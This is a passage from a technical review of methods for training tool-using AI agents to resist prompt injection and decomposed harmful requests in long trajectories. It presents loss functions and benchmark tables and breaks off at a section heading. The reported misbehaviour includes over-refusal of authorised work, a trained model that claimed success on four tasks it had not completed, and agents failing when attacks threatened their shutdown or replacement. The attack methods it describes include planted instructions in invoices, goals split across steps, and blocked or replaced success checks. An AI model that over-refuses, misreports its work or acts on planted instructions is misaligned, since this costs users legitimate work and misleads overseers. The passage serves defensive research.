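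The researchers ran such attacks on an ordinary agent and saved the history just after the user's final request. They threw out the cases where the harm had already happened, since no next action could prevent it. Then they gave the same model the whole goal in one plain request, with the same system instructions and tools. A model that overlooks a goal given in pieces may well refuse it when someone states it openly. The researchers used this refusal as the training target for the original history.

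Of 440 sampled responses, 52 passed a format check and a review by a judge model. Each had to end with FINISH, the action that stops the agent's software from running more tools, because a written refusal alone would not stop it.

To choose the mask, Dai and colleagues compared the target with what the model did when given the original history.

| The model's response to the original history | Trained tokens |
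|---|---|
| It stops safely | None |
| It decides to stop but writes no valid FINISH action | The FINISH action |
| Anything else, such as running the command | The whole target, including its reasoning |

They matched the saved histories with targets to make 74 pairs, of which 5 needed no correction, 22 a partial one and 47 a full one. But they kept only one target per history. Of the 36 safety examples in the final training set, 34 used the full target and 2 used the FINISH action alone, so the results provide almost no evidence about the value of partial supervision.

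Within the trained tokens, the weights were

$$w_j = \max\{1,\; 4\,\mathbb{I}[j \in E],\; 4\,\mathbb{I}[j \in D]\},$$

where $E$ is the first 16 tokens of the reasoning and $D$ is the tokens that begin the action and name FINISH. If a 60-token target had four decision tokens, these and the first 16 would make up a third of the tokens and carry two thirds of the weight.

In ReDiR, the acting model stays frozen, and the loss trains an encoder, a lightly adapted copy of the same model. Before every action, the encoder reads the history and produces eight vectors, which the software appends to the acting model's input. A second loss on 20 ordinary examples keeps the behaviour on harmless work close to the original. So ReDiR is evidence about where to put the loss, but not about what would happen if the same loss changed the agent's own parameters.

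The table gives the results in percent. A safe stop means the agent ended the run before doing the harm. The training did not use AgentDojo, which contains planted instructions.

| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | Safe stops, before → after | AgentDojo attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2 → 5.5 | 35.9 → 90.7 | 20.7 → 13.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2 → 0.0 | 34.0 → 98.6 | 17.1 → 11.8 |
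| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8 → 7.9 | 28.8 → 82.7 | 4.1 → 3.5 |

This is a large effect for 36 examples, all of which involved a file system. Attack success was also below 7% across eight other settings, such as databases and online shops, which suggests that the encoder learned more than the details of the file tools. The much smaller gains on AgentDojo make sense because every safety target ended the run, which is the wrong response to a planted instruction.

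Dai and colleagues tested the weights on 30 harmful tasks with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Setting | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Chosen weights: 4 on the first 16 tokens, 4 on the decision | 0 |
| No extra weight on the first tokens | 10 |
| Weight 4 on only the first 8 tokens | 13 |
| Weight 4 on the first 32 tokens | 1 |
| No extra weight on the decision | 6 |
| Weight 2 on the decision | 2 |
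| Weight 8 on the decision | 3 |

In another test on 30 tasks from the same three settings, two attacks succeeded with the chosen weights, so differences of one or two attacks mean little. Removing the extra weight on the first tokens clearly made results worse. Giving extra weight to only eight of them did no better than giving it to none, which is odd and suggests that the exact numbers would need tuning for another model.

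The source of the targets also mattered. No attack succeeded in this test when the targets came from the same model, but 1, 4 and 11 succeeded when they came from Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 respectively. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a model on responses from GPT-5. The problem may be worse in ReDiR because eight vectors have to steer a frozen model towards text it wouldn't normally write.

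In a test that came closer to a late hazard, the researchers inserted up to eight ordinary requests, each with a real tool call, between the earlier pieces of the attack and the final request. Two or three of 30 attacks succeeded at every length, with no upward trend. But eight requests are far fewer than the invoice agent's 54 steps.

### Weights from a model that has lost its refusals

Giving the first 16 tokens extra weight is crude, because refusals vary in how they begin. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, calculate a separate weight for each token of a safe response. (An unrelated method for compressing trajectories has the same name.) They compare the original model with a copy that has lost much of its tendency to refuse, because someone has removed the direction in its internal activity most closely tied to refusal. For token $y_j$ of a safe response to request $x$, the difference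 is

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{abl}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the altered copy. A large $r_j$ means that the token depends on the model's willingness to refuse. But a response often commits itself before its most distinctive word, so each token also receives credit for what follows:

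$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}.$$

The discount $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the credit reaches. Suppose the three words of "I cannot help" have differences of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores $G_j$ are 1.35, 2.3 and 0.6. The word "I" had the smallest difference but now scores higher than "help", because it leads to "cannot".

The method turns these scores into weights that average 1 in each response, so the weights distribute the loss among a refusal's tokens but don't change the balance between the refusal and the 54 earlier steps. Changing that balance in the invoice example would need a second factor, such as the 20 used above.

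Another part of the loss lowers the probability of harmful responses at up to ten positions where the model has shifted most towards them. It suppresses both the harmful token and likely alternatives, since the model may produce a synonym if only one word is suppressed. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Successful attacks |
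|---|---|
| None | 59.9 |
| Full method, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 27.1 |
| $\lambda = 0$, so no credit for later tokens | 43.6 |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ | 40.3 |
| Original model used in place of the altered copy | 42.1 |
| No loss on the safe response | 50.4 |

The last row, which Li and colleagues highlight, is a poor test of the weights because that version seems to drop training on safe responses altogether. In the row above it, the two models are identical, so every $r_j$ is zero and the refusal signal disappears from the weights. The gap between 42.1% and 27.1% is therefore a better estimate of what the signal adds, though Li and colleagues note that this version also causes a numerical problem.

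With $\lambda = 0$, the weights did no better than no refusal signal, so the benefit depends on passing credit back to earlier tokens. Only the middle setting worked well, and the researchers explored their settings on this same model. Across the five models they trained, attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best competing method on each model. However, the trained Llama model refused 17.2% of safe prompts in one test, up from 5.5%.

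All of this came from 400 single requests, with no conversations in the training data. Li and colleagues derive conditions under which such training limits the expected number of unsafe responses over $T$ turns, $\mathcal{R}_T$:

$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right]B + L.$$

$B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the original model would give to unsafe tokens in the situations the trained model encounters. A share $\rho$ of this risk comes from situations that resemble the training data, where training has cut the probability of unsafe tokens by at least a factor of $e^{\Delta}$. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between the training prompt and the real conversation, and $L$ is any new risk elsewhere. If $\rho = 0.8$, $e^{-\Delta} = 0.1$, $e^{2\varepsilon} = 2$ and $L = 0$, the bound is 36% of $B$.

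A long agent history could easily lower $\rho$ or raise $\varepsilon$, even though length doesn't appear in the brackets. The experiments used chat attacks without tools, so they didn't measure how well training on single requests would transfer to step 55 of an agent trajectory.

### What masking tool results leaves out

The usual mask excludes every tool result from the loss. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACC* that this weakens learning from distant evidence. A masked token can influence training only through later tokens that the loss covers. Most of that influence usually comes through the next action, which tends to depend on the latest result. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice at using an invoice it has just opened, but little at connecting it with something it read at step 12.

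Their remedy, Agent Context Compilation, gathers the documents from a trajectory into one long input, shuffles them, and trains the model to answer the original question directly. The documents stay masked, but the target changes, so the model can no longer reduce most of the loss by choosing sensible next tool calls. The table compares versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a long conversation, and GraphWalks, which tests whether it can follow links through a long list.

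| Training | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Search trajectories, ordinary agent loss | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| Search trajectories, compiled | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| Search, coding and database trajectories, compiled | 68.3 | 77.5 |

Ordinary agent training made the model worse at using long inputs, which fits the argument. But training on the compiled search trajectories lowered the GraphWalks score even further, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the form of the loss. The compiled examples also included reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Su and colleagues did not train a version with the tool results unmasked, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the mask itself does.

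Removing the loss mask would be a bad solution for safety data. About 90% of an evenly weighted loss would come from predicting invoices and bank records, and training on a poisoned invoice would teach the agent to write the attacker's instruction.

A better approach is to choose hazards whose correct response depends on distant evidence, and to put the loss on that response. If a supplier's bank account number at step 55 differs from the one at step 12, the target response could name both numbers and ask the user which is right. The model can't reliably predict the older number without finding it 43 steps back. But it can learn to refuse a request to relabel a payment by using only the latest message, so even a loss weight of 90 on that refusal wouldn't train it to look further back.

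## How is the agent kept from refusing ordinary work?

If an agent has a 1% chance of stopping needlessly at each step, and the chances are independent, it will abandon about 42% of invoice runs during the 54 harmless steps before the hazard:

$$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 0.42.$$

Developers limit unnecessary refusals by also training the model on ordinary work and harmless cases that resemble hazards, and by penalising changes in how it behaves on benign steps.

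A chatbot that wrongly refuses 1% of questions fails 1% of the time, but an agent can stop needlessly at any step of a long run. To keep needless stops from interrupting more than 5% of 54-step runs, the agent's rate must be below about 0.1% per step. For 200-step runs, the limit is about 0.03%. Rates that low are hard to measure, because the agent would have to complete about 3,000 ordinary steps, or 56 invoice runs, without a needless stop before a developer could be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.1%.

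Real stops probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the 42% too pessimistic. Suppose one job in ten contains wording that gives the agent a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and the other jobs carry no risk. The average rate per step is still 1%, but only about 10% of runs end early.

A needless stop also wastes less work if the agent can recover from it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a guard model that reviews each tool call. When the guard blocks a call, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that responded to its own doubts in the same way would lose much less work than one that ended the run.

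### Ordinary work that looks dangerous

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) defines over-refusal as stopping, or avoiding a necessary action, while there is still a safe way to finish an authorised task. It counts a failure only if the trajectory shows that the agent misjudged the risk or its permissions, because agents also fail through lack of skill.

The benchmark keeps the tools and workflow the same while varying how risky a task looks and whether it is allowed. For example, the invoice agent might be authorised to send payroll data to the company's own auditor, a task that looks risky. The table gives percentages for existing models.

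| Model | Completes authorised tasks that look risky | Acts safely on forbidden tasks that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |

The uncensored Qwen completed 90% of the authorised tasks, so the ordinary version's failures probably come from caution rather than lack of skill. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on forbidden tasks and completed twice as many authorised ones, which suggests that high safety doesn't require so much refusal. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif and colleagues found over-refusal rates from 7% to 33%. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rate and also committed the most unsafe actions.

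Yang and colleagues reduced over-refusal without retraining the agent. They used a separate model to rewrite the agent's next thought before the agent acted. This raised GPT-5.5's completion of authorised tasks to 57.8% and left its safety on forbidden tasks at 99.5%. An untrained model in the same role raised completion to 46.7% but lowered safety to 87.6%.

### Benign examples at the same depth

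Training data can include three kinds of example in which the agent should carry on.

| Example | At step 55 of the invoice run | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The agent opens an ordinary invoice and matches the payment | Treating a long history as a sign of danger |
| Harmless look-alike | The ledger tool says to validate the batch before continuing, and the agent does so | Ignoring every instruction in a tool result |
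| Hazard with a safe way to continue | An invoice asks for the ledger, and the agent ignores this and finishes the job | Stopping at every hazard |

Putting a look-alike and a hazard in the same document keeps the model from learning to use depth as a cue. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identify, Classify, Act* with emails, software documentation, medical guidance and reference articles. They kept an example only if removing the helpful instruction would change the correct response. Their reward goes up for each helpful instruction the model follows and down for each harmful one it follows. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, in percent.

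| Instructions in the training data | Harmful ones rejected | Helpful ones followed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.2 | 72.5 |
| Harmful only | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Helpful only | 65.8 | 94.6 |
| Both, in separate documents | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both, in the same document | 91.2 | 89.5 |

In Shi and colleagues' figures, training on harmful instructions alone slightly raised compliance with helpful ones, although they say it destroys that compliance. Training on mixed documents gave a much larger gain, but some over-refusal remained. On harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, accuracy after mixed training was 88.8%, compared with 93.2% for the original model and 72.8% after SecAlign. The study didn't test long agent trajectories.

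Training on harmless look-alikes of attacks can weaken safety a little. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained only on attacks refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data cut this to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

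### RAISED

Training an agent to resist planted instructions can make it skip legitimate steps. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in which a tool result pointed to a necessary step. In one, the user wanted a new password and the system emailed a verification code. The original model read the code and changed the password. A model trained to resist injections asked the user for the code, even though it had access to the email and had been told to finish the job alone.

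The original Gemma-4-12B completed all seven tasks of this kind. After supervised fine-tuning against injections, it completed none but claimed success on four. After SecAlign++, the revised recipe from *Meta-SecAlign*, it completed three. Dhouib and colleagues picked these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is. They suspect that the training discourages the model from acting on anything a tool result suggests, because the training data contains many bad suggestions and few good ones.

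In their method, a frozen copy of the model first writes small working environments, each with three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. The same model then solves each task. Many tasks require it to act on a tool result, for example by retrying with a corrected value from an error message. Some of this legitimate guidance is designed to look like an injection. In a separate call that doesn't see the user's request, the model then writes attacks to insert into the tool results.

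The training needs a measure of how far two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Dhouib and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree on every token $v$. Let $q_i$ be the frozen model's probabilities at position $i$ of the clean trajectory. The model in training sees either the clean history $h_i$ or the injected one $\tilde h_i$, in roughly equal shares, and has the same target in both cases:

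$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\right), \qquad h_i' \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}.$$

In the invoice run, the frozen model would read the supplier's invoice without the planted request and match the payment. The trained model would read the same invoice with the request included and learn to give the same probabilities to the same next tokens, so nothing in the loss would reward a refusal.

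The table gives results in percent. AgentDyn is a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside content may include legitimate instructions.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo tasks, no attack | AgentDojo tasks, under attack | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks, no attack | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
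| | RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| | RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 88.7 | 80.0 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 4.2 |
| | SecAlign++ | 88.7 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 1.5 |
| | RAISED | 87.3 | 84.1 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 0.1 |

With Gemma, both methods nearly eliminated successful attacks, but SecAlign++ lowered ordinary task completion on AgentDyn by 16 points, while RAISED lowered it by less than 2. RAISED's advantage is much smaller with Qwen. A prompt that marks tool results as data and tells Qwen not to follow instructions inside them also reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks to 0.9%, with slightly higher task completion and no training. The same prompt didn't help Gemma.

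RAISED's data and loss contributed about equally to Gemma's score on ordinary work in AgentDyn. Preference training on generic tool-use conversations gave 48.6%. RAISED's data alone raised this to 55.6%, its loss alone to 55.5%, and both together to 60.0%. When Dhouib and colleagues kept the loss but stopped asking for tasks that depend on guidance from tools, the score fell to 56.7%. Most of the data's benefit therefore seems to come from those tasks, though scores varied by about two points between training runs.

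This method needs a clean version of the history in which the original model already behaves well. For a poisoned invoice, the developer only has to remove the planted text. A harmful request from the user has no such version, because removing the request also removes the task. The agent also doesn't learn to warn the user about an attack, because the original model's history contained none. The training tasks typically needed only three to eight tool calls, and the results cover only attacks that were written in advance and not adapted to the trained model.

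### Penalties for changing benign behaviour

A similar penalty can protect ordinary work when the safety training teaches refusal:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hazard}} + \beta \sum_{i \in \text{benign}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid z_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z_{<i})\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the invoice run, the sum would cover the agent's 5,400 tokens before the hazard but not its response to the hazard, which training could still change. ReDiR's second loss has the same purpose. Shi and colleagues instead penalise divergence from a fine-tuned starting model on every response, including responses to harmful instructions, where the penalty may counteract some of the safety training.

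Preference training doesn't provide this protection, even though its loss includes a frozen copy of the model. That loss depends only on the gap between the better and worse responses. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of their log-probabilities, a small training step changes the better response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-.$$

Both responses can become less likely while the gap between them widens. Dhouib and colleagues trained on the same 5,000 trajectories with three methods, then measured drift from the original model on 500 ordinary questions. The average divergence was 0.044 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 for preference training and 0.001 for their own loss.

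A very small average divergence can hide a serious problem in long runs. Suppose training raises the chance of a needless stop from 0.01% to 1% per step. The divergence at the token where the agent decides whether to stop is about 0.0095, or roughly 0.0001 when averaged over the step's 100 tokens. That average is a tenth of the drift from RAISED's loss, yet 42% of invoice runs would end early. The developer should therefore count needless stops directly, and could give more weight in the penalty to tokens that choose an action.

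Longer training can also do damage that attack tests don't measure. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the number of SecAlign++ training steps for Nemotron, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on short Python problems also fell, from 64.6% to 13.4%.

### How much safety data to use

The most relevant comparison uses agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,199 trajectories of ordinary work, 460 trajectories in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of these for the same number of steps. The table gives the percentages of ordinary tasks completed and attacks avoided.

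| Training data | Ordinary tasks | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary work and safe continuations | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary work and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary work and more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| All three kinds | 49.7 | 66.3 |

Refusals made up 3% of the full training set, but without them the agent avoided only 13% of attacks. Replacing the safe continuations with more refusals did not make the agent safer, and it lowered the agent's score on ordinary work by 6.5 points. The attack test counts any run without the harmful outcome as a success, including runs where the agent refused or failed. The users in this test make benign requests, so in some of the successful runs the agent may have left unfinished a legitimate task that it should have completed safely.

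Training on refusals can quickly make chat models reject harmless prompts. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three models trained only on refusals were rejecting more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step. The best mixture also varied by model. With 95% benign data, one model still refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, while another refused only 79.0%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese model whose training data gained refusals but no general data, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, and restoring the general share fixed most of it, though these tests were very small.

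*DataRx* (2026) reports that a few good safety examples sharply reduced successful attacks on chat models, but that adding more examples sometimes increased successful attacks again. Training on refusals without tool calls can also disrupt an agent's normal work. In a pilot experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), some models kept at least 94.9% of their tool calls on benign requests after this training, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools on those requests.

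If loss is computed only on the refusals, training on runs with late hazards amounts to refusal-only training, even though 98% of the steps in an invoice run with one hazard are ordinary work. Counting steps therefore overstates the share of ordinary work in the training data. The developer should instead count the decisions that carry loss, and either include some ordinary ones or protect ordinary decisions with a penalty.

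No ratio works for every model, so the developer has to test several. A sensible rule, based on Yang and colleagues' objective, is to choose the agent that completes the most authorised work without exceeding a set maximum rate of unsafe actions. For late-hazard training, the authorised work in this test should include long runs.

Safety training can reduce over-refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with an explicit safety check and a refusal action, which lowered Phi-4's refusal of benign tasks from 43% to 19%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.0% to 28.5% on ordinary multi-turn tasks, but only from 12.5% to 13.5% on those with long contexts.

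### Scoring a safe stop

Suppose the invoice agent reads the planted request at step 55, sends nothing and stops, having safely finished 90% of the job. Kang and colleagues define a reward equal to the share of the task completed times a safety score, which is zero if the agent ever triggers the hazard. The table compares this reward with two described earlier, assuming each gives partial credit for partial work.

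| Outcome | Kang and colleagues | *ToolHazard* | *AgentDoG 1.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and ignores the request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops safely at step 55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Stops needlessly at step 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Finishes but also emails the ledger | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With partial credit, an agent that stops late loses little reward, which may be wrong if an unfinished reconciliation is useless to the company. But without partial credit, the safe stop at step 55 would earn 0, 0 and 0.25 under the three rewards, which is no better than leaking the ledger under the first two and worse under the third.

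*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4–57.9% of alarms from common safety monitors were for safe trajectories. An agent trained with a reward based on these alarms could learn to avoid the legitimate work that triggers them.

For evaluation, Asif and colleagues give each run one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate if a technical failure prevents a verdict. A single label can't record both behaviours when an agent rightly refuses to relabel a payment at step 55 and then abandons the last five invoices. A scorer could record separately whether the agent did any harm, whether it responded correctly to the hazard, and how much of the remaining authorised work it finished. The original model should also process the same invoices with no hazard present. If it leaves two of the last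 five undone, the safety training can't have caused those two omissions.

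## What is gained by searching for the placements where the agent fails?

Searching gives the developer training examples that the current agent gets wrong. Once the agent is fairly safe, it seldom fails on randomly placed hazards. Training on these failures has made models much harder to attack than training on fixed attacks. But most experiments have searched for the wording of a planted instruction, not the step where it appears. Apparently nobody has compared choosing that step by search with choosing it at random.

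### The loop

The developer runs the current agent on ordinary tasks with hazards placed in them. For each run, a search program chooses the type of hazard, the step where it appears and the channel that carries it, such as an invoice, an email or a saved note. The developer keeps the runs in which the agent fails, rewrites each one safely from the unsafe decision onwards, and trains the agent on the corrected runs. The search then starts again on the updated agent, which may fail on different placements.

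Let $x$ be a task, $\delta$ a hazard (its type, step, channel and wording) and $\ell$ the agent's loss when it meets that hazard. Random placement draws hazards from a fixed distribution $P$ and lowers the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\; \ell(\theta; x, \delta).$$

Search replaces the average over hazards with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{H}(x)} \ell(\theta; x, \delta).$$

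In words, the agent should do as well as possible against the worst hazard that each task allows. This is a *minimax* problem, because training minimises the loss that the search maximises. Such training is called *adversarial training*. The set $\mathcal{H}(x)$ should contain only hazards that could really occur in the task. The loss must also penalise unfinished work, or an agent could minimise it by doing nothing. No search can find the true maximum among all possible sentences, so in practice the agent trains against the worst hazard that the search finds.

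Finding placements where the agent fails helps reinforcement learning that compares eight attempts with their average, because the agent learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. If the agent fails 1% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups. If it fails 30% of the time, all eight rewards are the same in only about 6% of groups.

Search beats random sampling only if failures follow some pattern, or if the result of one attempt helps in choosing the next. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. One attacking model refined its attempts after seeing how the target responded, while another made the same number of independent attempts. The model that refined its attempts succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest when both had many attempts.

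*CoDeL* (2026) comes closest to searching over when the hazard appears. For each task, it builds a tree of the turns at which an attack can reach the agent, with different attack methods branching off each turn. It explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches more often if their attacks have succeeded so far. Each round's training set mixes attacked histories with clean ones, so the agent also practises on tool results that contain no attack.

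### SafeRSI

*AgentDoG2* applies the whole loop to an acting agent, under the name SafeRSI (for "recursive self-improvement"). The attacking model first studies a task to find the steps that later decisions rely on. In a scheduling task, for example, the agent chooses a meeting time based on an earlier check of who is free. The software then pairs one of seven strategies with one of six channels. The strategies include splitting a harmful goal into steps, replacing the agent's test of success, and blocking the permitted route to its goal. The channels include the user's instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, and the agent's memory.

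The same method produced ManipulationArena, a benchmark of 888 attack plans for 30 tasks, such as managing calendars, handling bank customers and checking patient records. Runs average about 24 agent turns, less than half the length of the invoice run. The attacking model got at most two tries at each combination of task, strategy and channel, and the developers kept plans from validated attacks on an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Attacks in the finished benchmark succeed most often against that same agent, at 74.4%, which this selection would tend to cause. The scores therefore don't estimate how often agents fail at typical hazards.

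The results show why a search should target the particular agent in training. Claude Opus 5.5 failed most often when the attack blocked its permitted route (67% of runs), which was the situation where GPT-6.1 Sol failed least often (38%). GPT-6.1 Sol failed most often when it faced shutdown or replacement (84%, against 44% for Opus 5.5). Hazards chosen for one of these agents would concentrate on the wrong problems for the other.

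SafeRSI started from Qwen3.8-27B and ran two rounds. In each round, a model attributed each failure either to the agent's judgement or to a missing safeguard in the *harness*, the software around the agent's model. For failures of judgement, SafeRSI rewrote the trajectory from the unsafe decision onwards and fine-tuned the agent on the safe actions. For missing safeguards, another model wrote new instructions or code, such as a permission check before a tool call. SafeRSI tested each set of harness changes on the same 50 tasks before accepting it.

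The training and test scenarios were separate, but the same attack method generated both. The table gives attack success rates on ManipulationArena and on two benchmarks from other teams, AgentLAB and AutoControl-Arena. It also gives accuracy on the BFCL tool-calling test. All figures are percentages. The last two rows add the AgentDoG-Step guard.

| System | ManipulationArena | AgentLAB | AutoControl-Arena | BFCL accuracy |
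|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and harness | 65.8 | 35.1 | 13.7 | 75.3 |
| After round 1 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 7.6 | 66.7 |
| After round 2 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 7.4 | 65.2 |
| After round 1, with guard | 21.4 | 22.1 | 4.3 | 67.4 |
| After round 2, with guard | 24.2 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 64.9 |

The first round cut attack success on ManipulationArena by more than half. But the project never tested the retrained model in the original harness, or the original model in the new harness, so the gain can't be credited to training alone. It also didn't train a model on randomly placed hazards, so we don't know how much the search contributed.

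BFCL accuracy fell by 10 percentage points over the two rounds, although *AgentDoG2* describes the system as preserving the agent's usefulness. The new harness may have blocked some legitimate calls. Training on corrected failures may also have weakened ordinary tool use, as refusal-heavy training did in other experiments. Testing the model and the harness separately would have helped explain this loss too.

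The second round achieved little. Attack success on ManipulationArena fell by 2.4 points without the guard and rose by 2.8 with it. Even if all 888 runs were independent, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points, and with only 30 underlying tasks the real uncertainty is larger. The second round also used a tenth of the first round's learning rate, so it may have changed the model too little to show what another round of search could do.

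### Searching for the wording during training

The clearest evidence that search itself helps comes from training on short exchanges. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with the kind of example that *Meta-SecAlign* uses, an ordinary request with an unrelated instruction planted in its data. Before each training step, an attacking model proposed eight versions of the planted instruction, the model being trained responded to them, and a judge scored how far it had obeyed each one. The most successful version became the starting point for the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trained on the most successful instruction found. The search for the next batch of examples then ran against the updated model.

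They also changed the preference loss. Write $x$ for the clean input and $\tilde x$ for the same input with the planted instruction. The new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid \tilde x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid \tilde x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The usual loss also gives the frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the attacked input. Because the frozen model is easy to hijack, this keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove. The new loss compares the trained model with what the frozen model would do without the attack, much as RAISED does. For any one example, both losses push the parameters in the same direction, but the new loss pushes harder where the planted instruction changed the frozen model's preference most.

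The table separates the effect of the search from that of the loss. It gives the percentage of 1,024 test prompts for which a search method not used in training found a working attack within 800 attempts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, usual loss | 89.1 | 93.7 |
| Searched attacks, usual loss | 29.2 | 60.9 |
| Searched attacks, new loss | 12.3 | 13.3 |

For Llama, the search accounts for most of the improvement. Qwen was trained on attacks saved from the Llama run, which required no new search but didn't target Qwen's own weaknesses. This may be why the searched attacks helped Qwen less than Llama until the loss was also changed, although the models differ in other ways.

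The search found many failures that fixed tests would have missed. Six standard attack templates together succeeded against the first Llama model on only 1.8% of prompts, while the search succeeded on 89.1%.

In an even more controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced only the planted instructions in the data for another training method, SecOPD, with attacks saved from their own search. On DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks with strong prewritten attacks, the attack success rate for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 48.4% to 15.5%, and the model completed slightly more tasks under attack. The search had targeted a different, much smaller model, so attacks found by searching against one model can be useful for training another.

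All this training used single exchanges rather than agent trajectories, but it carried over to agents. In 80 cases from *AgentDojo*, with up to 800 attempts at each, attacks succeeded in 78.8% of cases after *Meta-SecAlign* training and in 8.8% against the Qwen model trained with searched attacks and the new loss. That model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before training. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget might gain more from stronger attacks than from longer prefixes, at least for planted instructions. But *AgentDojo* runs average only 3.5 tool calls, so the result is weak evidence about behavior at step 55.

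### A cheaper substitute for search

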